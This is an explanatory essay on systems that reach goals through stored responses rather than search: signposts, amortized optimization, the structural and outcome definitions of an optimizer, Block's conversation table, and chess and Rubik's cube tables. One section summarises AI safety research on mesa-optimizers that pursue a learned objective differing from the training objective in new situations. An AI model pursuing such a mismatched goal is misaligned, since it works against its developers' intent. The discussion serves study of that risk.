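# Lookup tables and trained policies that reach goals without internal search

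## Search, stored responses and two definitions of an optimizer

Some systems reliably reach a target from many starting points without searching while they run. They return responses that people or programs worked out earlier and stored, or that training built into them. Tables of perfect play for chess endgames work this way, as do the tables behind ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Some neural networks that play chess or produce text may too, though it is harder to tell how they work inside. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to call such systems optimizers, and about whether the absence of search matters in the situations a system was built for or only outside them.

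### A route planner and a set of signposts

A driver who wants to get home can use a route planner. At each junction, the planner works out possible routes, compares their lengths and displays the first turn of the shortest. Alternatively, the driver can follow signposts that somebody has put up at every junction, each with an arrow to the next turn for home. Both methods bring the driver home from any junction on the map, and if the signs are right, the routes are equally short. Someone who saw only the car's movements could not tell which method the driver was using.

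Both methods are policies, which are rules that give an action for each observation or situation. The signposts form a lookup table, a policy stored as explicit entries with one response for each listed input. Each arrow is a cached response that somebody worked out beforehand and the driver only retrieves. The planner instead performs internal search. While it runs, it generates several candidate actions or plans, scores them against an objective (here the length of the route) and chooses by score.

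One-step comparison falls between search and stored responses. It means choosing among the immediately available actions by their stored or predicted scores, without looking further ahead. For example, suppose each road leaving a junction has a board showing the remaining distance home by that road, and the driver takes the road with the smallest number. *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, by the operations researcher Warren Powell, describes a class of policies that go from situation to decision "without solving an embedded optimization problem". The class includes lookup tables, linear rules and neural networks. It seems to exclude the driver's rule, since picking the smallest of several numbers is a small minimization problem.

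Real software uses signposts of this kind. Strasser, Botea and Harabor (2015), in *Compressing Optimal Paths with Run Length Encoding*, start from a first-move matrix, a square table in which the cell $m[s,t]$ holds the first edge of a shortest path from junction $s$ to junction $t$. To extract a whole route, a program reads $m[s,t]$, moves to the far end of that edge and repeats the step from there until it reaches $t$. It is easy to see why this works. If the edge leads from $s$ to $s'$ and has length $w$, then

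$$\mathrm{dist}(s',t) = \mathrm{dist}(s,t) - w,$$

so the remaining distance falls at every step, and on a finite map the traveller must arrive. The argument needs every $w$ to be positive. Strasser and colleagues give the counterexample of two junctions joined by zero-length edges in both directions. Each may hold a correct entry that leads to the other, and the traveller then shuttles between them forever.

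Their program stores the matrix in compressed form and finds an entry by binary search within a row. This search locates a stored answer without comparing routes, so it does not count as internal search.

*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares search with stored answers on a road network of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard search method, works outward from the start in order of distance. An average query scans 9.3 million junctions and takes about 2.2 seconds. Looking up the answer in a complete table of distances between all pairs of junctions would take 0.06 microseconds, the time of a single memory access, but the table would need more than a petabyte of memory and take about 145 hours to compute. Bast and colleagues call it impractical. Much of their survey concerns methods that combine search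 with stored results. One of these, contraction hierarchies, takes five minutes to add shortcuts to the map beforehand, after which a query scans 280 junctions in 110 microseconds.

The table is so large because it covers every destination. If home is the only destination, one search backward from home across the whole map yields every arrow. An average query already scans about half the junctions, so finding all the arrows takes roughly as much computation as two queries.

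Most tasks are harder to handle with a table than this one. Powell's example is a set of rules for patients, where the situation includes age, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and more. Six such attributes with ten values each require a million entries. A designer can instead use a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and train it to produce good responses. The training distribution of the resulting policy is the range and frequency of situations in its training. For a table, the counterpart is the set of situations for which it has entries. Situations that the training data or the table did not cover are off-distribution.

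For example, if a flood closes a bridge, the arrow still points toward it. A planner finds another route if someone has removed the bridge from its map. Otherwise, it sends the driver to the same flooded road.

### Paying for optimization in advance

Direct optimization means solving each problem from scratch against an objective when it arises, as the planner does at every junction. Amortized optimization means doing that work earlier, through precomputation or training, so that each later answer takes little computation, as with putting up signposts. Extra computing time often lets a direct optimizer improve its answer to the current problem, but it doesn't help a purely amortized system, because the quality of that system's answer depends on what it has already stored or learned. Many systems combine the two, for instance game programs in which a trained network suggests promising moves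 and a tree search examines them.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the idea a formal version. The task is to solve many related problems of the form

$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y;x),$$

where $x$ is the particular problem, $y$ a candidate solution, $f$ the objective and $y^\star(x)$ a best solution. When the task is to control a robot, $x$ might be the robot's joint angles and velocities, and $y$ the torques to apply. An amortized method trains a model $\hat y_\theta(x)$, with parameters $\theta$, to predict the solution directly from the problem. (Amos considers solutions that vary continuously, so a choice between roads at a junction fits the scheme only by analogy.)

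Training can take one of two forms. Regression compares the model's predictions with known solutions and minimizes the average squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\,\lVert y^\star(x)-\hat y_\theta(x)\rVert^2.$$

This requires solved examples, which have to come from an expert or from a slower solver. It also runs into trouble where a problem has several good solutions. If half the examples pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error goes straight into the obstacle. Objective-based training needs no solved examples. It adjusts $\theta$ so that the model's own predictions score well under $f$:

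$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\, f(\hat y_\theta(x);x).$$

Here the drawbacks are that training usually needs the gradient of $f$ and can settle on solutions that are only locally best.

Both formulas average over $p(x)$, the distribution of problems, which formally represents the training distribution. Errors on problems that have no weight under $p(x)$ do not affect either average, so training does not directly constrain the model's answers to those problems. How good those answers are depends on how the model generalizes.

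Amos calls a model fully amortized if it maps $x$ to a solution without access to $f$. A semi-amortized model uses $f$ while it runs, for example by starting from a learned first guess and improving it with a few steps of gradient descent. Full amortization can save a great deal of time. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network that encodes images of handwritten digits handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

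However, "fully amortized" describes only what the model has access to. A network with no access to $f$ might still have learned an internal stand-in for $f$ during training, and a procedure that searches for solutions that score well on it. From the outside, it would look like any other fully amortized model.

### The structural and the outcome definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements, such as outputs, policies, plans or strategies, that "score high according to some objective function", and that function must be "explicitly represented within the system". Behavior alone cannot satisfy this structural definition. The paper's example of a bottle cap is meant to illustrate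 this. The cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs and found one that holds water.

The same distinction applies to models produced by a training procedure. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and the criterion it uses to select models the base objective. If the trained model is itself an optimizer under the structural definition, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. A network that had learned to plan routes by searching would be a mesa-optimizer, while a route planner whose programmers wrote the search by hand is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. On their account, a table that learns the correct output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimizer.

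Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, starts from the outcome instead. An optimizing system is a physical process in which some part of the world "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". More formally, a system qualifies if it tends to evolve to the target set from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, and if that tendency persists when something disturbs the system. This outcome definition does not require search or a represented objective, and it does not separate the thing that optimizes from the thing being optimized. A ball in a valley, taken together with the valley, meets the definition because the ball still ends up at the bottom if someone moves or pushes it. It would not end up there if someone turned it into a cube.

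The planner is an optimizer in the structural sense because it compares routes by a length that it computes. Together with the driver, the car and the roads, it also forms an optimizing system in the outcome sense. The signposts are not optimizers in the structural sense, because whoever computed the arrows did the searching. The signs are a product of that search, as the bottle cap is a product of its designer. But the driver, the roads and the signs together are an optimizing system in the outcome sense, with home as the target and every signed junction as the basin. If someone tows the car across the county overnight, the driver follows the arrows from there and still gets home. The remaining distance falls at each sign, much as the ball's height falls in the valley.

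The outcome definition allows for differences of degree. Flint proposes to measure, among other things, how many kinds of disturbance a system withstands and whether a very small change can point it at a new target, which he calls retargetability. A planner needs only a new address, while signposts for a single home need new arrows at many junctions. But a first-move matrix with an entry for every destination does no searching and is as easy to redirect as the planner, since the program only has to read a different column. Retargetability and internal search are therefore separate properties, even if they often occur together.

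Both definitions have weaknesses. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) find that the outcome definition works well for behavior but poorly for the computation inside a system. For example, an image classifier maps a huge variety of pictures to a single label, which looks like convergence on a small target, but this hardly seems to be the kind of optimization that worries anyone. NicholasKees and janus prefer to think in terms of search, but admit that they do not know quite what search is. Textbook algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them and refine the set, but people often do something else, such as reasoning about the constraints on a solution before they have any candidate. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that this, together with how little researchers can see inside neural networks, makes it hard to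 check whether a given model is one.

### Why training might produce search, and why that matters

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would favor search over stored responses. Suppose an environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which calls for its own policy, and training has a total of $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Training can use $g(x)$ of those bits to build an algorithm that applies $x$ bits of its own in whatever situation it meets, and divide the remainder among the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

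$$\frac{P-g(x)}{N}+x.$$

If the effort needed to build the search is proportional to its power, so that $g(x)=cx$, search is the better choice as soon as the number of situations, $N$, exceeds $c$. Stored responses work better when there are few situations, but with very many, too little effort is available for each response. The model leaves out a good deal, as its inventors say, and other pressures work against search. For example, a penalty on running time favors responses worked out in advance.

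AI safety researchers care about the difference because a system that searches for ways to reach a goal may act in unforeseen ways in new situations, since it can compute actions it never took in training. It chooses these actions by its mesa-objective, which may have matched the base objective only in the situations that came up in training. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a system could competently pursue the wrong goal. NicholasKees and janus worry most about general-purpose search, which can take on a wide range of problems and break each one into manageable parts while it runs.

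## Blockhead: a table that holds every sensible conversation

Philosophers of mind have a similar dispute to the one about search and stored responses, over whether intelligent behavior is enough to make a system intelligent or whether it also matters how the system produces that behavior. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that it does matter. His main evidence is an imaginary machine that can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject just by looking up replies that people wrote beforehand. Other writers call the machine Blockhead, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present it as a knockdown objection to that test.

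The idea is older than Block's paper. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces it to a short 1956 passage by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They imagined a machine whose designer had chosen a response in advance for every possible input, and remarked that it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting the usual idea of thought.

### The account that Block attacks

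In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages for a fixed time with a person and a machine, both out of sight. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. A behaviorist, who explains mental terms by what people do or would do, might define intelligence as the ability to pass this test.

Block first improves this definition so that he can attack its best version. Human judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, picked out words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore drops the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" replies can be defined without circularity. He also replaces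 the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, since a paralyzed person, or one who has decided to play dumb, still has the capacity. The resulting definition is that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

This version survives the usual objections to behaviorism. Those objections work well for pain, because a stoic can hide pain and an actor can fake it. An intelligent being can also hide its intelligence, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent one could fake intelligence perfectly in every conversation it might have. Block offers his machine as an example of an unintelligent system that could.

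### How the machine works

A typist can produce only finitely many strings of letters in an hour, so people could type only finitely many sequences of sentences in that time. Some of these sequences read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team listing all of these conversations. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

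The judge types a sentence, $A$. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with $A$, picks one at random and types its next sentence, $B$. When the judge answers with $C$, the machine finds the conversations that begin with $A$, $B$, $C$, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is over. Block also describes a smaller variant, a tree that branches for every remark the judge could make but holds only one reply after each. In both variants the policy is a lookup table whose input is the whole conversation so far and whose output is a cached reply.

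If the team has done its job, the machine can reply sensibly to anything, so the improved account counts it as intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. A two-way radio also gives out sensible remarks that someone else thought of, but the person at the other end has to hear each question, while Block's team can finish its work before the judge arrives. The machine therefore has a capacity to reply that the radio lacks, and Block concludes that this capacity is not sufficient for intelligence. Under the doctrine he calls psychologism, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information.

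The argument depends on the judgment that the machine is unintelligent, and Block argues that this judgment is more than prejudice against unfamiliar mechanisms. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology worked very differently from ours. He also thinks a programmed machine would show intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems. He compares the table to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. The games look brilliant, but nobody who knows the method credits the man with the brilliance. Block says the table lacks "richness" of information processing. He admits that he cannot say much about what richness is, but a counterexample does not need a full theory behind it, just as we could reject a definition of life that counted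 paper clips as alive without having a full theory of life.

### From conversation to action

Block extends the argument to a robot. He says its senses could deliver information in only finitely many distinct patterns without making it less intelligent. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras and pass on grids of black and white dots. For a given grid size and length of time, there are only finitely many sequences of pictures, so programmers could in principle list a response to each.

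In general, any deterministic agent with finitely many possible observations and a bounded lifetime has a table with identical behavior. To prove this, let $O$ be the set of possible observations and $T$ the number of steps in the agent's life. The agent starts in a fixed internal state $s_0$. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, moves to a new state and acts:

$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = g(s_t).$$

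The functions $u$ and $g$ may involve any amount of search, learning or reasoning. Since $s_0$ is fixed, $s_1$ depends only on $o_1$. Then $s_2$ depends only on $o_1$ and $o_2$, and by induction $s_t$ depends only on the observations up to step $t$. So there is a function $F$ with

$$a_t = F(o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

A table that lists the value of $F$ for every observation history of length 1 to $T$ gives the same action as the agent in every case. With at least two possible observations, the number of entries is

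$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |O|^t = \frac{|O|^{T+1}-|O|}{|O|-1},$$

which is at least $|O|^T$ and less than twice that. An agent with two possible observations and a life of ten steps needs 2,046 entries. With ten possible observations and twenty steps, it needs more than $10^{20}$.

The index can leave out the agent's own past actions, because the observations determine them. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, simplifies Block's machine in the same way. He adds that if the agent acts at random, the designer can make the random choices while building the program, and a judge who meets it only once will not notice.

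The agent's lifetime must be bounded, because an agent that ran forever would have infinitely many histories. Block's machine can therefore pass only tests of limited length, but Block replies that no person could pass a test that lasted five hundred years either.

Many tables can be far smaller than this, because the right action often depends only on the present situation. An arrow at a junction is correct however the driver got there, so one entry per junction is enough. In conversation, though, the right reply can depend on the whole exchange, as when the judge asks "What was my first question?" Robots can face the same difficulty, and researchers who proposed stored plans for them had to argue about both table size and program length.

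### How large the table would be

Suppose a conversation is 1,000 characters long and uses 50 different symbols. The number of possible strings is

$$50^{1000} \approx 10^{1699}.$$

Nearly all of them are gibberish. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, so someone who has read the text so far is, on average, about as uncertain of the next character as of a coin toss. At that rate, the number of plausible strings is roughly

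$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}.$$

A conversation of 1,000 characters is about 200 words, or a minute of speech. The observable universe contains an estimated $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to store $10^{221}$ of the plausible conversations of this length, or $10^{1619}$ of all the possible ones.

Block's tree is smaller because it needs only one machine reply to each remark by the judge. If the judge types half of the characters, there are about $2^{500}$, or $3 \times 10^{150}$, plausible sequences of remarks to prepare for. But a table of plausible conversations is not enough for Block, because a judge can type something implausible.

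Block roughly estimates that an hour's test would require $10^{1500}$ strings, from a hundred sentences with $10^{15}$ meaningful choices for each. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible. The account he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary case can refute such a claim even if nobody could build the machine.

Block also suggests that something like the machine might be physically possible. Matter might be infinitely divisible, so that there would be no limit to what a small volume could store. The test might use Basic English, which has only 850 words. Or the designers might aim only to match an ordinary, easily bored person, and combine a modest number of trees with tricks like those in ELIZA. These suggestions are weaker than his main reply. Even in Basic English, twenty remarks of ten words each allow $850^{200}$ conversations, which is more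 than $10^{585}$. And a program that relied on many tricks to pass would no longer be a plain table, so Block would need a new argument that it was unintelligent.

### What a limit on size rules out

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle but argues that a judge in the real world can rule the table out. He models his argument on interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier puts random questions to a prover and the chance that a false claim survives shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

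Suppose a machine does well in at least three quarters of $k$ randomly chosen conversations. The probability that it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations is then below $e^{-k/16}$, or about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. This step takes the judge from a sample of behavior to a general capacity. A machine that relies on memorized replies can have that capacity only if its storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. From the smallest volume that physics appears to allow for storing a bit, and from the age of the universe, Shieber derives a generous ceiling of $10^{200}$ bits for everything there is. The critical length is therefore about

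$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 670$$

bits, which at one bit per character comes to 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. If the ceiling were $10^{1200}$ bits, the judge would still need only about 4,000 characters. Infinitely divisible matter would not help either, according to Shieber, because current physics limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely matter divides.

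This is a strong argument about evidence, but it depends on how the judge chooses questions. Shieber's calculation assumes random draws from all possible conversations. Designers who could predict a judge's favorite topics might need only a much smaller table. Shieber also claims only that Block's example gives no practical reason to doubt that whatever passes is intelligent, not that he has shown it is.

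In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) makes a similar point with arithmetic. He imagines a person in a room who cannot add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses each number in turn to find the next subdivision, then copies out the sum printed in the last one. Book A needs $10^{200}$ entries. Even if the universe had $10^{100}$ atoms, as Levesque allows, each atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ entries. A partial version would be useless, since a book with $10^{20}$ of the answers would almost never contain the sum of a randomly chosen list.

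Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. His main target is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese writes fluent Chinese replies by following instructions in a book. Levesque objects that Searle and Block both ask us to imagine a book like Book A, which cannot exist, and to draw conclusions from it about how real behavior could arise.

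But Levesque agrees that a person using Book A would not be adding. Nor would a person using a small book with the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers, which has a million entries and could easily exist. So looking up differs from adding in its procedure, as Block says. The size of the full table still matters, because it means that anything that gives correct sums over the whole range must use a different procedure.

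In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the table to argue against claims that no computer could pass the Turing test. He imagines a table that gives a person's next action after every possible conversation history of up to $10^{20}$ bits. The table is absurdly large but finite, so the function it represents is computable. Anyone who thinks machines cannot pass must therefore argue about resources, for instance by claiming that every program that passes needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the test. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim, and it looks even less plausible now that language models on ordinary server hardware can converse fluently at length.

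Some philosophers use efficiency as a criterion for mind. On their view, a compact program that passes the Turing test must contain concepts and ways of reasoning, while an exponentially large table need not. Aaronson finds this view interesting but takes no position on it. Block had already considered a similar definition, which requires a system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replies that this definition concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds it ambiguous, since some version of his machine may qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and human beings may fail to qualify if it must avoid the explosion altogether.

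Block adds that even an efficient program might not think. A computer could reproduce a person's behavior by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body, without exponential growth, and he thinks one could argue that such a computer would not be thinking. This argument is much weaker than the one about the table, because the simulation would reproduce everything that happens in the person's brain. Shieber reports that Block later said it went too far.

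### Where the entries came from

McDermott asks what a table that really worked would have to contain. An Aunt Bertha who is good at arithmetic would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table must store a time for every character as well as the words. It also needs a test with a fixed limit and judges who do not compare notes, since otherwise they would discover that the same questions always bring the same replies. Even after restricting the judge mostly to common words and to 500 characters per turn, McDermott counts about $10^{367}$ possible inputs for a single turn. He puts the whole tree at about $10^{17{,}500}$ nodes. (Fifty turns at his rate would actually give about $10^{18{,}350}$, but either number is hopeless.)

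McDermott then objects to Block's team of writers. If an actor answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, that is plainly cheating. Suppose instead that a vast number of actors record answers to every possible next remark just before the judge types it. The judge is still talking to actors, only with a delay. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, and finally record the entire tree before the test begins, and McDermott sees no point at which they stop being the judge's real conversation partners. He therefore rules out tables that come from people acting out every conversation.

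He replaces them with a computer program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it has conscious experience. The program runs in a loop: it reads a remark, reacts to it using stored information, updates that information and waits for the next remark. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that machines can run, often "unroll" loops by writing out the repeated steps one after another. Because the test is finite, a compiler with unlimited resources could unroll this loop completely. The result would be only nested instructions of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that", which is Block's table. Each step preserves the program's behavior. McDermott sees no step at which an intelligent program could have stopped being intelligent, so he concludes that the table has mental states if the model does.

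A defender of Block has two good answers. First, a long series of small changes can add up to a large one, even if no single step marks the boundary. Second, the finished table contains replies, so the compiler must have worked out the model's reply in every possible conversation, which looks like doing the model's thinking in advance. McDermott's description of the transformations as "perfectly mindless" seems true only of the rules for rewriting the program, not of the computation needed to fill in the answers.

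The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same construction. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is about consciousness, and "GLUT" stands for giant lookup table. He argues that a table matching a human being is so improbable that one should ask how it came about. In his view, the obvious answer is that somebody computed it from a description of a human brain, and in doing so ran through an immense number of human minds. When the table then talks about consciousness, it passes on someone else's words, like a cellphone. If the designers instead generated tables at random and picked one that seemed human, the source of that talk is whatever did the picking. The agent theorist Scott Garrabrant later proposed a related conjecture about the origin of tables that behave like agents.

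Yudkowsky thinks a table that matched a human by sheer luck would not be conscious. Block likewise holds that a table produced by "a cosmic accident" would be just as unintelligent as one that people wrote. In Block's view, the machine is unintelligent because its processing is simple, while the origin of its entries explains why it appears intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different kind of reply. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the machine's linguistic behavior already shows this, so one doesn't have to look inside. Block anticipated one possible example, the machine's ignorance of recent news, and objected that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe would not know the news either. To succeed, the reply would need an example of something that every intelligent speaker can say but the machine cannot.

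### Reaching a goal without intelligence

If an agent reliably steers part of the world to a target, from many starting points and despite disturbances, an equivalent table put in its place will do the same. The table gives the same actions after the same observations, so the world moves in the same way. This holds for as long as the table has entries, and for any disturbance outside the agent, because the agent could respond to such a disturbance only through its observations. It may not hold if something damages the agent itself, because a broken planner and a table with missing entries can fail in different ways.

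By the outcome definition, the table together with its surroundings is therefore an optimizing system whenever the original agent was, at least over that lifetime. The table is not an optimizer under the structural definition, even if the agent was one. Block and McDermott can accept both conclusions and still disagree about whether the table thinks, because they both assume that it behaves as well as the original. If Block is right, a system can reach its goals in every situation it meets without having any intelligence.

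Success alone therefore does not show whether a system searches. A system with little memory that succeeds over an enormous range of inputs cannot be storing a separate answer for each, but it need not be searching either. Someone who follows Book B gets the right sum for lists that nobody has added before, without generating, scoring or choosing between candidate answers.

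## Chess endgame tables: perfect play read from a file

Chess players have for decades used complete tables similar to Block's conversation table, which nobody could build. An endgame table, or tablebase, covers every position that can arise with a given small set of pieces and records how each one ends if neither side makes a mistake. As with the signposts, one entry per position is usually enough, but castling and a rule about draws depend on earlier moves, and both cause errors.

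Richard Bellman proposed endgame tables in 1965, and Ken Thompson later built many of them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the checkers program Chinook owed much of its strength to a table of eight-piece endings, and the chess computer Deep Blue used tables for five-piece endings and some six-piece endings.

### Working backward from checkmate

A searching program works forward from the position on the board. Retrograde analysis works backward from finished games. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) sets the method out in terms of sets of positions. Let $L_0$ contain the positions in which the player to move has already lost, which in chess are the checkmates, and let $W_0$ be empty. A program then repeats two steps:

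$$W_{i+1} = \{p : \text{some legal move from } p \text{ leads into } L_i\}$$

$$L_{i+1} = L_0 \cup \{p : p \text{ has legal moves and all of them lead into } W_i\}$$

A position is won for the player to move if at least one move wins, and lost only if every move loses. The round in which a position first enters the won or lost set gives its distance from mate in half-moves (moves by one player). When the sets stop growing, the remaining positions are draws.

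In one ending with king and rook against king, the white king is on c7, the white rook on a1 and the black king on a7, with Black to move. The rook attacks the whole a-file and the white king guards b6, b7 and b8, so Black is checkmated and the distance to mate is 0.

The program then takes back White's last move. The rook could have come from any of the seven squares from b1 to h1, so each of those positions, with White to move, gets the entry "mate in one". Next, the program takes back a move by Black. If the black king was on a8 and the rook on h1, Black's only legal move was to a7, where White mates in one, so that position is lost for Black in one more White move. If Black also had a move to a position without an entry, the program would have to leave this one blank for now. One step further back, with White to move and the white king on d7, White can play the king to c7 and mate on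 the next move. No mate is faster, so the entry is "mate in two".

Bain and van Hoff (1994), in *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)*, give the result for all 28,056 positions with Black to move, counting rotations and mirror images only once. Of these, 27 are checkmates, 78 are one White move from mate and 246 are two moves away. The largest group, 4,553 positions, is fourteen moves from mate, and the 390 positions furthest from mate are sixteen moves away. In all 2,796 draws, Black can take the rook at once or is stalemated, meaning Black is not in check but has no legal move. There are no other draws, because White can win any position where it is White's turn and the rook is still on the board.

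Bain and van Hoff point out that working out each entry separately would take too much computation. The backward method avoids this by reusing each result for the positions one move earlier. It is a form of dynamic programming, which engineers also use for problems with uncertain outcomes, such as avoiding collisions between aircraft.

### Why play from the table cannot fail

For a position $p$ with White to move, let $d(p)$ be the number of White moves to mate when both sides play their best. For a position $q$ with Black to move, let $e(q)$ be the number of White moves still to come, so that $e(q)=0$ at checkmate. Draws count as infinitely far from mate. White wants the smallest number and Black the largest, so in positions that White wins,

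$$d(p) = 1 + \min_{q} e(q), \qquad e(q) = \max_{p'} d(p').$$

Here $q$ runs over the positions White can reach in one move, and $p'$ runs over the positions Black can reach from $q$ in one move if $q$ is not checkmate.

White's policy is to move to a position $q^\star$ with the smallest stored distance, which means that $e(q^\star)=d(p)-1$. If that is zero, the game is over. If not, Black has to move, and whatever position $p'$ Black chooses,

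$$d(p') \le e(q^\star) = d(p)-1.$$

The distance therefore falls by at least one with each pair of moves. It is a positive whole number whenever White is to move, so White gives mate in at most $d(p)$ moves.

This resembles the signpost argument, except that an opponent now chooses every second step and tries to keep the program from reaching checkmate. The opponent cannot prevent it, and a weak defence only shortens the game. In Flint's outcome definition, the checkmates are the target and the won positions are the basin of attraction. If someone rearranged the pieces into another won position during the game, the program would still win.

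The program never looks beyond its own next move. With a king and rook, White has at most 22 moves to compare. A program that relied only on searching to checkmate would have to look 31 half-moves ahead to find the longest of these wins.

A table that recorded only wins, draws and losses would not support the same proof, because its user could shuffle the rook between won positions indefinitely without completing the win. The proof uses only the relation between each position and its neighbors, so one pass is enough to check a finished table. This check is useful because programs that build tables can have bugs. Bain and van Hoff do not guarantee that their table is correct, though its totals match those of an earlier one.

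The falling quantity can be something other than the shortest distance to mate. In *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains*, Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2018) studied a short list of rules for the same ending. White mates if possible, and otherwise tries to shrink the rectangle in which the rook confines the black king. If White can do neither, it usually brings its own king closer. They proved that, until the rectangle is very small, three such moves either shrink it or keep it the same size and bring the white king nearer to a key square beside the rook.

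Janičić and colleagues checked the rules by working backward through all 175,168 positions with White to move. The check took about five seconds, exposed some bugs in their first version and then confirmed that White always mates within 33 moves, about twice as many as perfect play needs. The rules replace a large table with a small procedure, as Levesque's pamphlet on addition does. They still involve a little search, because the program tries moves until one satisfies a rule, and one rule looks ahead for a mate on the following move.

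### A puzzle small enough to store whole

The 2×2×2 Rubik's cube has no opponent, and a complete table of moves for it takes up less space than a typical photograph. The cube consists of eight corner pieces. Hold one of them still, to fix how the cube sits in space. The other seven can be in any order, and six of them can each have any of three orientations, which determines the orientation of the seventh. The number of states is therefore

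$$7! \times 3^6 = 5{,}040 \times 729 = 3{,}674{,}160.$$

Three faces can turn without moving the fixed corner. Each can make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn, which gives nine possible turns.

To build the table, a program starts from the solved cube and applies all nine turns. For each state it reaches, it stores the turn that leads back. It then applies the nine turns to each of those states and finds 54 new ones, then 321, and so on. Just over half of all states (1,887,748) are nine turns from the solution. Only 2,644 are eleven turns away, and none is farther. Building the table takes about 33 million trial turns. Each entry is either one of the nine turns or a mark for "solved", which fits in four bits, so the table occupies 1,837,080 bytes, or about 1.8 MB.

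To solve a cube, the program converts its state to a number, reads the four bits stored at that position in the table, makes the turn they encode, and repeats. Each turn brings the cube one step closer to solved, so the program needs at most eleven turns.

A program without the table has to search for a solution each time. The simplest method is to try all sequences of one turn, then all sequences of two, and so on. If the program never turns the same face twice in a row, there are $9 \times 6^{n-1}$ sequences of $n$ turns. For a cube that needs eleven turns, it would go through about 109 million shorter sequences before starting on those of the right length. A much better method is to search outward from both the scrambled and the solved cube until the two searches meet, which involves about 75,000 states in the worst case. Building the table takes about as many trial turns as 250 of these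 worst-case searches.

Both programs find solutions of the same length. As with the flooded bridge, they would behave differently if the cube jammed so that only two of the three faces could turn. The table would still list turns of the third face. A search program with a corrected list of turns could solve the 29,160 states that are solvable with two faces, and it would show that the rest have no solution by trying every possibility.

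A table like this for the ordinary 3×3×3 cube, which has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ states, would fill more than 20 billion gigabytes. Programs therefore search, often using pattern databases, which store results for simplified versions of a problem. *Learning to Play* describes these databases as a generalization of endgame tables that a program can use at every stage of a search.

### What the chess files contain

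An endgame table can also store moves. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) presents a table for a Chinese board game. Each entry holds the outcome, the distance and the best first move. Most chess tables leave out the move, so the program lists the legal moves, looks up the position after each and picks the move with the best value. It is debatable whether this one-step comparison counts as search.

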